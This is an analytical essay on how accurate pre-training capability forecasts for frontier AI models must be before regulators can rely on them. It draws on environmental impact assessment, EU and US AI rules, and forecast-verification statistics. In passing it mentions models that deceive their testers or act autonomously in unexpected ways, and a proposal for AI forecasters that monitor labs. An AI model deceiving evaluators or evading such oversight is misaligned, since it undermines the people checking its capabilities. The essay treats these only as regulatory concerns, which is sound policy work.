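# How accurate must pre-training capability forecasts be to anchor regulation?

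## Predictions before a permit and before a training run

A capability forecast is a developer's statement, made before training an AI model, of what the finished model will be able to do and how sure the developer is. Developers already make rough forecasts for their own planning. A regulator could demand to see them. It could also anchor a rule to them, meaning that a legal consequence would depend on the forecast. Whether that is sensible depends on how good the forecasts are and how the regulator uses them.

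Suppose a company plans to start training a large model in two months. It tells the regulator how much computing power the run will use. It expects the model to be good at finding flaws in software, but to stay below the capability threshold for cyberattacks, the level at which the company's own safety policy requires stronger safeguards. There is no model to test yet. The regulator can put the forecast on file, plan extra tests, require better security before the run begins, or tell the company not to start. Any of these responses can be a mistake if the forecast is wrong, and some of the mistakes are much more serious than others.

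For more than fifty years, environmental regulators have asked how a dam or a mine will affect the surrounding water, air and wildlife before approving it. Researchers have since checked whether the predictions for many of these projects came true. AI has no comparable record, so the environmental one is worth examining.

### How an environmental impact assessment works

The US Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act in December 1969, and President Nixon signed it on 1 January 1970. The Act requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement of the environmental effects of any major action that would significantly affect the environment. "Action" here covers permits and funding for private projects as well as the government's own building work. Americans call the document an environmental impact statement. The general name for the study is environmental impact assessment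 (EIA), and most other countries have since adopted some version of it. The steps look much the same everywhere. Take a company that wants to open a quarry near a village:

1. Screening. The authority decides whether the quarry needs a full assessment at all, usually from its size, its type and the sensitivity of the site.
2. Baseline. Consultants measure conditions before any work starts, such as the water level in the village wells and the dust in the air.
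3. Prediction. The consultants estimate how the quarry will change those measurements. They may run a groundwater model, look at similar quarries, or just use professional judgement.
4. Significance. They judge whether the change matters. A half-metre fall in the water table means little for a deep well and a great deal for a shallow one.
5. Mitigation. The company promises measures to reduce the harm, for example spraying its roads to keep the dust down.
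6. Decision. The authority approves the quarry, refuses it, or approves it with conditions.
7. Follow-up. Someone monitors the wells and the dust after approval, compares the results with what the company promised, and corrects what has gone wrong. Legal duties to do this vary a lot between countries.

In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the US statute prescribes a process and leaves the result to the agency. An agency can therefore publish a prediction of serious harm and approve the project anyway. In some other countries, the authority can refuse consent because of what the assessment predicts, so an assessment carries more legal weight there.

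Whether a prediction can be checked depends on its wording. An auditor can check the prediction that "the water in the nearest wells will fall by no more than half a metre in five years", provided that someone keeps measuring the wells, but not that "impacts on groundwater will be minor". Capability forecasts can have the same problem. A forecast that a model will be "broadly comparable" to its predecessor is hard to prove wrong. A developer can make a checkable forecast by predicting that the model will score between 60 and 70 percent on a named cybersecurity test, with a stated set of tools.

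### How a training run works

Before a training run, a company plans the size of the model, the amount of data and the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) the training will use. It has to reserve enough chips for the run well ahead. Its engineers then train a series of much smaller models by the same method, fit a formula called a scaling law to the results, and extrapolate it to the full-sized run.

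Pretraining comes next, and can take months. The model learns to predict text, and the engineers track its pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. A pretrained model predicts text well but is a poor assistant, so the developer then does post-training. This is mainly reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. The developer then tests the model, including for dangerous abilities, and releases it. Developers often keep changing a model after release, with more post-training or new tools.

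The natural time to make a forecast is after the small trial runs and before pretraining, when the developer has a scaling law but has not yet spent most of the pretraining budget. The developer can update the forecast later by testing partly trained versions of the model. Those later forecasts should be easier, but they come too late for some decisions, such as whether to start pretraining.

What a forecast must cover also depends on where one model ends and the next begins. The European Commission treats a model's life as beginning with the large pretraining run and counts everything the provider later does to it as development of the same model. On that reading, a complete forecast made at the start would have to cover post-training and tools that the developer may not have planned yet.

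### Four uses of a forecast

The heavier the legal consequence, the more accurate the forecast has to be.

Under a disclosure requirement, the developer files a forecast, but no regulatory decision depends on it. Governments and outside testers can use the forecast to prepare. If it is wrong, they will have prepared for the wrong thing, which is a minor problem. Even a bad forecast has some value, because people can compare the dated prediction with the finished model.

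A regulator can also use the forecast as a trigger for scrutiny, so that a model expected to come near a threshold gets extra tests or outside evaluators. A false alarm, where the forecast gives a warning but the model doesn't cross the threshold, wastes some of the testers' time. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, reports that automated comparisons with earlier models take days. It says tests of whether a model removes a particular obstacle to serious harm take a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the first findings are worrying. A miss, where the model crosses the threshold without a warning from the forecast, is worse, though the ordinary tests before release may still detect the crossing.

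Both kinds of forecasting error do more harm when the regulator sets conditions on the training run. It might require stronger protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the removal of some biological data, or a pause for tests at set points. If the forecast wrongly predicts a dangerous capability, the developer pays for security it did not need and may lose weeks. If the forecast misses one, a dangerous model is stored on poorly protected servers before anyone has tested it.

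A regulator relies on the forecast most when deciding whether to permit a training run. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) raised the option of licences for deploying frontier models and potentially for developing them. To decide on a development licence, a regulator would need some idea of what the run will produce. It would need the same to enforce a cap on how low pretraining loss may go, if it applied the cap before the run. Unlike lighter uses of the forecast, refusing a run also prevents anyone from finding out whether the forecast was right, because the model is never trained. A regulator that refused too many runs would therefore collect no evidence of its mistakes, while any forecasting error on the runs it allowed could become public.

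### What the rules ask for in December 2026

Neither the EU AI Act nor the laws of California and New York require developers to forecast a specific model's capabilities before training it. The EU comes closest, through a voluntary code and an argument that companies can make to avoid some duties.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, as it stood in July 2026, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of it becoming known that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of the Act's preamble, gives the legislators' reasoning that providers can know early because training takes a lot of planning, including allocating compute in advance. The Commission therefore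 expects providers to estimate their compute before the large pretraining run starts. In the notification, providers give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how they arrived at it. The estimate is a forecast of an input that the company controls and has to budget for anyway.

The Act's procedure makes room for a capability forecast only when a provider above the compute threshold argues that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission wants the provider to include what it knows about the model's achieved or anticipated capabilities, and it accepts benchmark scores forecast from scaling analyses as evidence. The burden of proof lies with the provider, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission agrees, the duties that come with systemic risk no longer apply, though the provider must notify again if the facts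 change substantially. A low forecast therefore benefits the provider, which makes optimism bias, the tendency of forecast errors to lean in the project's favour, a concern here.

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act, goes further. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most advanced models, requires signatories to define tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities. For each risk with such tiers, they must estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must state its assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate goes in the company's safety framework, which the company must confirm within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks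 before putting the model on the market.

That is a capability forecast, and for a company that notifies while still planning, it could fall due before the run or early in it. But the company only has to forecast when some model will cross a line, and the forecast need not cover the run now in preparation. According to the chapter's preamble, the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, will treat information about future developments as subject to change, so a company could easily explain away a missed date.

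Two other parts of the chapter bear on forecasts. Signatories must act before continuing development if they can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, so this duty depends on a prediction. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must also leave a safety margin that takes into account, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". They can do this only if someone has recorded how past assessments compared with what happened.

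California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to models that already exist. The archived text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company can count as a frontier developer once it has begun training and intends to use that much compute, so planned compute partly determines who the law covers. The main duties come later. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes how they assess dangerous capabilities, summarise their risk assessments when they deploy a new model, and send the state regular summaries of any assessments of the risk from using their models internally. No provision requires a forecast before training. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that SB 53 omits many of the stricter requirements, including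 pre-training ones, of its predecessor SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. A developer that published a forecast would face limited legal risk, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must register by that day, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November. They will also have to establish and publish safety protocols, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, which says the governor signed the original Act in December 2025 and the amended version in March 2026. The amendment moved the Act towards California's law, and New York now uses the same $500 million revenue threshold to define a large developer, according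 to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has sections on transparency, reporting and developer disclosure, but no section heading mentions planned runs or forecasts. Its section on rulemaking authority might let officials add detail later.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report on planned training runs. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

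The companies' own policies mostly rely on measurement too. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve developers' policies as of December 2025. Nine set out when evaluations happen and eight gave conditions for halting development, but the usual trigger was a test result. Microsoft ran a first set of tests during pretraining and repeated them after pretraining and before deployment. Anthropic's policy at that time was to monitor models during pretraining and pause if one matched the capabilities of a model that needed security the company did not yet have. OpenAI's policy gave forecasts a small role. If they suggested that a model might pose a severe risk during development, the company would choose a point before release to apply its framework.

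These companies do forecast capabilities, though less formally. The Frontier Model Forum describes research and assessment teams working together to identify which planned training runs may bring a large jump in capability. They consider the compute, improvements in method that act like extra compute, and whether the model is a major launch. They typically skip the heavier assessments for a model they expect to stay well below the frontier. If they expect it to go well beyond the frontier, they may study possible threats before training and change the safeguards or the training data. This is much like the screening step of an EIA, except that the developer does the screening and no law requires it to disclose the result.

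### A proposal to share the forecast

In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) proposed that companies tell governments, and where possible the public, what they expect from a frontier training run before it begins. He built on a promise sixteen companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to assess their models' risks "before and during training" as appropriate, and to be open about how they do it. Under his proposal, companies would report the model's expected capability level and whether they expect it to approach any risk threshold. They would also report the dates of the run, the compute, a description of the pretraining data, the location of the computing cluster, the security measures, and which teams will test the model and for how long.

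This is disclosure in the sense used above. Belfield wants to give governments and testers time to prepare, and to let outsiders compare what a company said before the run with what it did afterwards. He also suggests checking the forecast before the model exists by using scaling laws, which relate compute, data and the length of the run to one another and to the expected capability. If a company's figures fit together, outsiders can have more confidence in them, and if they don't, someone should ask why.

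That check is useful but fairly weak. Compute, data and duration all come from the same plan, and a scaling law links them quite directly to pretraining loss. Loss is linked much more loosely to a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a weapon, so the figures could all be consistent and the capability estimate still be wrong. Belfield accepts that surprises happen during training, so he also asks companies to explain how they will watch for them.

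He takes up three objections. The first is that companies might find the work burdensome, and he replies that they already hold all of this information. That seems clearly right for compute and dates. For capability, he assumes that companies have made predictions because their other commitments call for them. But the policies that METR compared cover tests much more than forecasts, so some companies may have less on file than he thinks. The second objection is that publication could help attackers, for instance by revealing security weaknesses. The third is that competitors could learn about costs and release dates. To address both, he would give the sensitive details only to home governments and weigh the public benefit case by case, so it is unclear how much of a forecast the public would see.

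### How far the comparison with environmental law goes

A quarry company and an AI developer each know more about their plans than the regulator does, and each gains from a prediction that its project will be harmless. Regulators in both fields screen by size because it is easy to measure early. They also have to decide whether a prediction should assume that promised mitigation will work. The Commission's position on AI is that a provider cannot escape the systemic-risk category by pointing to safeguards it has built or plans to build.

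Engineers planning a quarry already know how deep it will be, so the uncertainty in an environmental impact assessment (EIA) is about how the surroundings will respond. Before a training run, by contrast, the developer doesn't know what the model itself will be able to do. Even a good capability forecast doesn't predict harm, which is what an EIA tries to predict. Predicting harm also requires estimating who will use the model, for what, and against which defences.

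Abilities are also harder to measure than water levels, which come out nearly the same whoever lowers the tape into the well. Two teams that test the same model can get very different results, depending on how much effort they put into elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and further training to bring out what the model can do. OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, treats any one-time elicitation effort as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. So forecasters have to state how much elicitation they assume. Even then, a forecast that looked correct on release day can look too low a year later because someone found a better way to use the same model.

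A quarry also stays where it is. An authority can inspect it, fine its owner or shut it down, and most of the damage will be nearby. Because a model is a file, copies can spread beyond the reach of any safeguard, and Anderljung and colleagues list this rapid proliferation among the main reasons frontier AI is hard to regulate. Follow-up can repair some of the damage from a bad environmental prediction, but it can do much less once a model's weights are public or stolen.

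AI also offers fewer cases to check than environmental auditors have, since they can draw on a great many approved projects. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. With so few developers, it will take a long time to learn how often their forecasts are wrong.

A developer can train a model, test it for weeks, and still keep it off the market, whereas building a dam already affects the river. For risks that arise only with wide release, such as misuse by people with few resources, the AI regulator can therefore mostly wait for those tests. The Frontier Model Forum names some abilities for which waiting is less safe: acting autonomously in unexpected ways, deceiving the people who run the tests, and anything that would be especially dangerous in the hands of a sophisticated adversary who stole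 the weights during training. For these, someone has to choose the safeguards before there is a model to test, relying mostly on a forecast.

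## How accurate a forecast must be for a rule to rest on it

Whether a regulator can rely on a forecast depends on how often it is wrong in each direction and how much harm each kind of mistake does, so no single accuracy figure is enough to decide. A forecast that is good enough for choosing which models get an extra week of testing may be far too inaccurate for choosing which ones a company is allowed to train.

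In 1884 Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 tornado forecasts, of which 96.6 percent were correct. Two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2 percent of the time. Tornadoes had occurred on only 51 occasions, and Finley had predicted 28 of them (Murphy 1996, *The Finley Affair*). An AI developer that always forecast "below the threshold" could score similarly well for years without ever giving a useful warning.

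### What a wrong forecast costs

Meteorologists use a simple model of what a forecast is worth to the person acting on it. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces it to the early twentieth century. A precaution costs C, and the loss is L if the bad event happens without it. For an AI regulator, C might be the cost of guarding an AI model's weights more tightly during training, and L the harm from a model that crosses a capability threshold without that protection.

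Suppose a crossing has probability p and would cause a loss L if no precaution were taken. The precaution costs C whether or not the crossing happens, and skipping it costs pL on average, so it is worth taking whenever p is greater than C/L. If it costs a hundredth of the possible loss, the regulator should insist on it at any probability above 1 percent. Low ratios occur in practice. Richardson lists estimates of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. For a dangerous AI model, L is very hard to estimate but probably large compared with the price of better security.

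When the forecast is a plain yes or no, three more numbers matter. The base rate s is the share of runs that cross the threshold. The hit rate H is the share of those crossings that the forecast warned about. The false-alarm rate F is the share of the other runs, the ones that stay below, that drew a warning anyway. If the regulator requires the precaution after every warning, false alarms cost F(1 − s)C per run on average, correct warnings cost HsC, and misses cost (1 − H)sL. The expected cost of following the forecast is the sum:

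F(1 − s)C + HsC + (1 − H)sL

Always taking the precaution costs C, and never taking it costs sL. The forecast is worth following only if it is cheaper than both.

Suppose the precaution costs C = 1 and a crossing without it costs L = 100, so that C/L = 0.01. Suppose also that one run in ten crosses the threshold (s = 0.1) and the false-alarm rate is 0.2. Never taking the precaution then costs an average of 10 per run, and always taking it costs 1. If a forecast catches nine crossings out of ten (H = 0.9), false alarms cost 0.18, correct warnings 0.09 and misses 1.00, for a total of 1.27. Relying on this forecast is therefore worse than protecting every run. At the same false-alarm rate, a forecast helps only when H exceeds about 0.93. The cost is 0.78 at H = 0.95, and 0.1 for a perfect forecast with no misses or false alarms.

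Out of every 100 runs, this forecast clears 73, and one of those 73 crosses the threshold. That is 1.4 percent, and the precaution is already worth taking at 1 percent. In general, a forecast can justify skipping a precaution only if the share of cleared runs that cross is below C/L, and can justify imposing one only if the share of warned runs that cross is above C/L.

The table keeps s = 0.1 and F = 0.2 and changes only the relative cost of the precaution.

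| C/L | Cheaper policy without a forecast | Hit rate above which the forecast helps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Always take the precaution | 99.3% |
| 0.01 | Always take the precaution | 92.7% |
| 0.05 | Always take the precaution | 62% |
| 0.1 | Both cost the same | 20% |
| 0.3 | Never take the precaution | 77% |
| 0.5 | Never take the precaution | No hit rate is enough |

In the bottom row, the forecast gives too many false alarms. Even if it caught every crossing, only 36 percent of the runs it warned about would cross, too few to justify a precaution that costs half as much as the loss.

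The hit rate a forecast needs also depends on the base rate, the share of runs that cross the threshold. With C/L at 0.01, a hit rate of about 60 percent is enough if one run in fifty crosses, but the forecast needs about 98 percent if three in ten do. As AI models in general get closer to a threshold, more runs will cross it, and a forecaster whose skill hasn't changed could go from useful to harmful.

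The value of real weather forecasts also depends on the user. Richardson studied five-day forecasts of rain over the northern hemisphere in one winter. People whose precautions cost about 30 percent of the loss got up to 40 percent of the benefit of perfect forecasts, while people whose precautions cost less than 20 percent or more than 60 percent of the loss got none. Finley's tornado forecasts were less accurate than always forecasting no tornado, but by the same arithmetic they were worth following for anyone whose precautions cost between roughly 1 and 28 percent of the loss.

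The model assumes that the precaution works completely and that the user cares only about average cost. Richardson relaxes both assumptions. If the precaution prevents only part of the harm, L counts only that part, which raises C/L. A user who dreads a large loss will act at a probability lower than C/L. Most people would want a regulator to be this risk-averse about a catastrophe, since society may not get many more tries for the costs to average out.

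### How far below the threshold a forecast must fall

Suppose a rule requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores T or more on a certain test, and the developer forecasts the score before the training run. The forecast error is the actual score minus the forecast, with mean b and standard deviation σ. If b is positive, models score higher on average than their developers forecast, which is how optimism bias would appear here.

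If the errors follow a normal distribution, the actual score has a 5 percent chance of exceeding the forecast by more than b + 1.645σ. A regulator that accepts at most a 5 percent chance of a miss should therefore clear a run only if the forecast is below

T − b − 1.645σ

Inspectors who check products against a legal limit do much the same. JCGM (2012), an international guide to such decisions, uses the term "guard band" for the gap between the limit and the reading an inspector will accept.

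*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports a median error of 4.3 percentage points for a new way of forecasting test scores and 21 points for a standard one. This example assumes a threshold of 50 points and normally distributed errors with zero bias. The median error is then 0.674σ, so the margin is about 2.4 times the median error.

- With a median error of 4.3 points, σ is about 6.4 and the margin about 10.5. The regulator can clear any run with a forecast below about 39.5.
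- With a median error of 21 points, σ is about 31 and the margin about 51. The cut-off is below zero, so the regulator can't clear any run, however weak the developer expects the model to be.

Every point of optimism bias lowers the cut-off by another point. Greater caution also lowers it. If C/L is 0.01, the regulator should accept only a 1 percent chance of a miss, and with the smaller error the cut-off falls to about 35.

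A regulator that wants to refuse a run needs a forecast that exceeds the threshold by some margin. In JCGM's example of speeding tickets, where the limit is 100 km/h and the radar's uncertainty is 2 percent, police need a reading of 107 km/h to be 99.9 percent sure that a driver was speeding. To be 95 percent sure that a model will cross the 50-point threshold, the regulator would need a forecast above 60.5 with the smaller error, or above 101 with the larger one, which no percentage score can reach. A forecast with the larger error therefore gives no basis for either clearing a run or refusing it.

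These calculations make strong assumptions: normal errors, the same spread for every run, and a next run that resembles the earlier ones. Test scores stop at 0 and 100, so errors as large as 21 points can't really be normal. The cut-off below zero is best read as a sign that the forecast contains too little information. The formula also treats b and σ as known. When an inspector estimates the spread from only ten samples, JCGM raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 1.83, which would move the 39.5 cut-off to about 38.

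Fat tails, meaning that very large errors are more common than a normal curve allows, would do more damage. Suppose the median error stays at 4.3 points but the errors follow a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common way to model fat tails. The cut-off for a 5 percent chance of a miss falls from 39.5 to about 37, and the cut-off for a 1 percent chance falls from 35 to about 24.5. A regulator couldn't detect fat tails from the median error, because the largest errors can grow without changing it. The regulator would also need to see the largest past errors, which are rare.

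### How long a track record must be

Suppose a regulator wants evidence that fewer than 5 percent of the runs a developer clears go on to cross the threshold. If the true rate were 5 percent, the chance of n clearances in a row without a miss would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5 percent at n = 59. The developer would therefore need 59 clearances without a miss to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the miss rate is under 5 percent.

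Nuclear engineers face the same problem when they decide how many simulated accidents to run. *Non-parametric Statistical Safety Analysis Tools to Support ATR Conversion to LEU* (Hallee 2019) gives 59 simulations for 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 percent, 93 if the engineers set the worst result aside, and 299 if they want to bound a 1 percent rate. A single missed forecast would likewise raise the number of forecasts required from 59 to 93. Doctors have a shortcut for the same calculation. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues 1995) explains that a complication not seen in n operations may still have a rate as high as 3/n. The shortcut is for series of more than 30. After ten forecasts without a miss, the exact calculation still allows a miss rate of 26 percent.

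There are few frontier runs to learn from. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted the notable models each year that used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, and found a historical median of three. At that rate, collecting 59 forecasts would take about twenty years. Cases accumulate faster above a fixed compute threshold. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP. In May 2025, it projected that about 10 notable models would pass the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028.

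So the whole industry might produce 59 forecasts for very large runs within a few years, if every developer had to file them. But a pooled record could hide one careless company among several careful ones, and a single company would need far longer to build its own record. The oldest forecasts would also concern much smaller models made by older methods, since Epoch AI's main projection has the compute of the largest run growing 4.6-fold a year, or nearly a hundredfold in three years. A developer can't build a record much faster by filing twenty forecasts about one model. If the model is better than expected at one thing, it is probably better than expected at others, so the twenty errors provide much less evidence than twenty independent ones would.

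Even 59 runs may be too few, because many of them could be so far from the threshold that anyone would have forecast them correctly. The example with C/L = 0.01 needed a hit rate of 93 percent. To demonstrate that rate with the same confidence, a developer would have to forecast about 40 crossings without missing any. If one run in ten crosses the threshold, that takes about 400 runs.

A regulator could require fewer clean frontier forecasts if it had other reasons to trust a developer's forecasting. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues that when an event has not happened yet, analysts should use everything they know about it, because a 95 percent bound alone can mislead decision-makers. For example, if forecasts on medium-sized runs gave the regulator as much confidence as 19 clean frontier forecasts, 40 more clean frontier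 forecasts would be enough. It would be hard to agree that the medium-sized runs deserve that much weight, because a developer will say they are a good guide to the large run, and that is the claim in question.

### Calibration and scoring

A yes-or-no forecast gives the regulator less information than a probability does. If the developer gives a probability, the regulator can require cheap security measures when it is 2 percent and reserve expensive ones for when it is 40 percent. Richardson found that every user benefited more from the weather centre's probabilities than from its single yes-or-no forecast.

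This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events with a forecast chance of 10 percent happen about 10 percent of the time. If crossings happen in 5 percent of the cases where a developer forecast 1 percent, a regulator that trusts the forecasts will fail to require needed precautions. With a long enough record, it could correct for this by treating a forecast of 1 percent as 5 percent. The forecasts must also distinguish risky runs from safe ones. If 10 percent of all runs lead to crossings, a developer could be perfectly calibrated by forecasting 10 percent for every run, which wouldn't help the regulator decide which runs need precautions.

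*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) says a forecast can be good because it matches what the forecaster believes, matches what happens, or helps someone decide. The match with belief is a serious worry for a regulator, since a developer may privately expect a model to cross a capability threshold and still file a low forecast. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe.

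The best-known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who believes the probability is q but reports p expects a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the squared term is smallest when p = q. A developer that believes the probability is 30 percent but reports 5 percent has an expected score of 0.27, compared with 0.21 if it had reported 30 percent.

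That difference in score won't change developers' behaviour unless it has consequences. A developer will accept a slightly worse score if a low forecast spares it months of delay. The regulator would have to attach money to the scores, or demand wider margins from developers with poor ones.

The Brier score also distinguishes poorly between forecasts of rare disasters. If a crossing happens after a forecast of 1 percent, the score is 0.980, and after a forecast of 0.1 percent it is 0.998. Yet a regulator with a C/L of 0.005 would have required the precaution after the first forecast and waived it after the second. Richardson shows that the Brier skill score, which compares the forecast with the base rate, measures the average benefit to users spread evenly across all values of C/L, so users with very low ratios barely affect it. For one set of heavy-rain forecasts, the skill score was only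 0.06, but the users who gained most got about 60 percent of the value of perfect forecasts. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It penalizes the same two forecasts by 4.6 and 6.9, so it suits a regulator that worries mainly about overconfident clearances.

### What each use demands

A forecast used only for disclosure needs no minimum accuracy, because no decision depends on it. It still needs to specify a named test, a level of elicitation, a date and a probability, or nobody can score it. The later uses all require a track record, and a few years of disclosure alone may be the only practical way to get one.

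Extra scrutiny before release doesn't require a much more accurate forecast, because the ordinary tests still take place. If those tests catch four out of five of the crossings that the forecast missed, the extra tests can prevent only a fifth of the loss, so a C/L of 0.01 becomes 0.05. In the table above, the required hit rate falls from 93 to 62 percent. The extra tests are also fairly cheap, so the regulator can set the trigger at a low probability and accept many false alarms.

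How accurate a forecast must be to set conditions on a training run depends on the condition. Better security for the weights costs little compared with the loss if a dangerous model is stolen, and tests after training come too late to help. If C/L is 0.01, a forecast could excuse a developer from that security only if fewer than one in a hundred cleared runs crossed the threshold, and showing that takes 299 cleared runs with no crossings. No developer has close to that many, so the sensible rule is to require the security of every developer above some size. Removing biological data or pausing for weeks costs much more relative to the harm prevented, so a moderately accurate forecast can help the regulator pick the runs that need these measures.

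A rule that requires permission to train needs the most accurate forecasts. Refusing a run forfeits all the model's earnings and its benefits to users, so C is large and false alarms become the main worry. If that loss were half the harm a correct refusal prevents, more than half of the refused runs would have to be real crossings to justify the rule. With a base rate of one in ten and a 90 percent hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to stay below 10 percent. To measure that rate, the regulator would have to let some runs go ahead despite a warning, or rely on a record from before licensing began.

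### Letting forecast probabilities trigger the rule

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, by the economist Abaluck (2026), proposes tying regulation to forecast probabilities. Abaluck thinks that waiting until tests reveal a dangerous capability may be too late, and that companies have too little incentive to reduce risks that mostly fall on other people. Under his proposal, a government agency or an outside body would run several AI forecasting models with read-only access to every frontier lab's code, training runs and research notes. Each model would independently estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the lab's plans went ahead. If the combined estimate passed a set limit, frontier development would pause for a human audit. Development would resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period.

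Abaluck wants the questions to be as precise as contracts on a betting market. In his example, evaluators suppose that OpenAI releases GPT-7 with general access for developers before June 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. They then estimate the chance that a biological incident to which the model contributed substantially kills at least a million people by June 2029. This is a forecast of harm, which is much harder to make than a forecast of capability.

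One advantage of the proposal is that the company no longer writes the forecast used to regulate it, although it could still hide information, for which Abaluck suggests heavy penalties. Another is that the evaluators can update their estimates during a training run. It is much less clear whether those estimates would be accurate enough. In Abaluck's comparison, the best language models forecast about as well as the median member of the public who took part, and worse than superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts. He would therefore add human superforecasters until the models catch up, and he hopes that inside information will help the evaluators forecast better.

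Since disasters are rare, he would validate the evaluators on more frequent events, such as release dates, the scores of unreleased models and minor security incidents. This is a reasonable start and would expose evaluators with no skill. But good calibration on events with a 30 percent chance is weak evidence of good calibration on events with a one-in-a-thousand chance, where a tenfold error could decide whether a lab has to stop. Nobody can score a forecast about a deployment that the regulator has stopped, either.

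Abaluck does not set the limit. He considers a 10 percent chance of extinction within a year clearly too high and says even a modest risk could justify a shutdown. In the cost-loss model, the limit is C/L, where C is the cost of a pause and L is the loss it would prevent. For a loss as large as extinction, that ratio could be smaller than any probability that people or models can estimate reliably.

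The cost-loss model partly supports the objection that precaution shouldn't wait for a forecast. ECMWF, the European weather centre where Richardson worked on these questions, explains that someone who knows only how often an event happens should always take a precaution if its cost is low enough compared with the loss. For AI, this means C/L must be below the base rate of crossings, and good security for frontier runs very likely qualifies. The objection is weaker for expensive measures. If every large run had to pause for a month, the cost would fall mostly on models that were never going to cross a threshold, and a forecast that sorted the runs even moderately well could avoid much of it.

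The EU's treatment of systemic risk already follows part of this logic, since the duties apply by default unless a provider successfully argues for an exemption. This suits a period of weak forecasts, because the duties still apply if a forecast fails to convince the Commission. The remaining danger is that the Commission accepts a forecast that underestimates a model's capabilities, so a provider seeking an exemption should have to disclose its past forecasting errors and include a safety margin based on their size.

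## How accurate environmental predictions turned out to be

Researchers who checked environmental predictions against what happened have reported success rates from under 30 percent to 85 percent. Much of that spread comes from how strictly they scored the predictions and which ones they left out, so using these figures to judge how far to trust a forecast requires knowing how the researchers arrived at them.

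### How an audit works

To audit predictions, an auditor extracts them from an old assessment, finds records of what happened, decides what counts as accurate, and rates each prediction. The choices made at each step can change the result a lot.

A University of Aberdeen team audited four British projects. Clark, Bisset and Tomlinson describe the audits in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987), the proceedings of a 1985 conference in Banff. The team counted only statements about changes in the natural environment as predictions. It would count a forecast of a chemical's level in the water around a factory, for example, but not a forecast of how much of the chemical the factory's effluent would contain. It also ignored descriptions of similar projects elsewhere unless the assessors predicted the same effects for the new project.

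At the same conference, Paul Culhane presented an audit of 29 US environmental impact statements. He found 1,105 passages about the projects' future consequences, including economic and social ones. His team classified each passage by features such as its subject and how certain the writers were. When one investigator independently repeated part of the classification, 11.5 percent of the results differed, so even deciding what an assessor had predicted took some judgement.

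The records are usually a bigger problem. Most auditors arrive years after construction and depend on whatever others chose to monitor. They need measurements from before and after the project, and ideally also from a similar place the project didn't affect, because a river can change for other reasons. At a steelworks in Redcar, in north-east England, the assessors had predicted air pollution from the steelworks alone. The monitors recorded pollution from every source in the area, and the Aberdeen team couldn't separate out the steelworks' share.

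Some of Culhane's ratings show what counted as accurate. The US Army Corps of Engineers predicted that a new reservoir in Ohio would separate into layers in summer, with a warm upper layer 10 to 20 feet deep and almost no oxygen in the deep water. Years of measurements agreed with this, although the upper layer was usually closer to 10 feet than 20, and Culhane rated the forecast "close". He gave the same rating to a promise that rock blasting in a Massachusetts harbour would shake the nearest building by no more than 0.5 inches per second. The strongest reading was 0.53, which he rounded down, and nearly all the others were below half the limit. (A small child jumping on a carpeted floor in one of the houses produced 0.52.)

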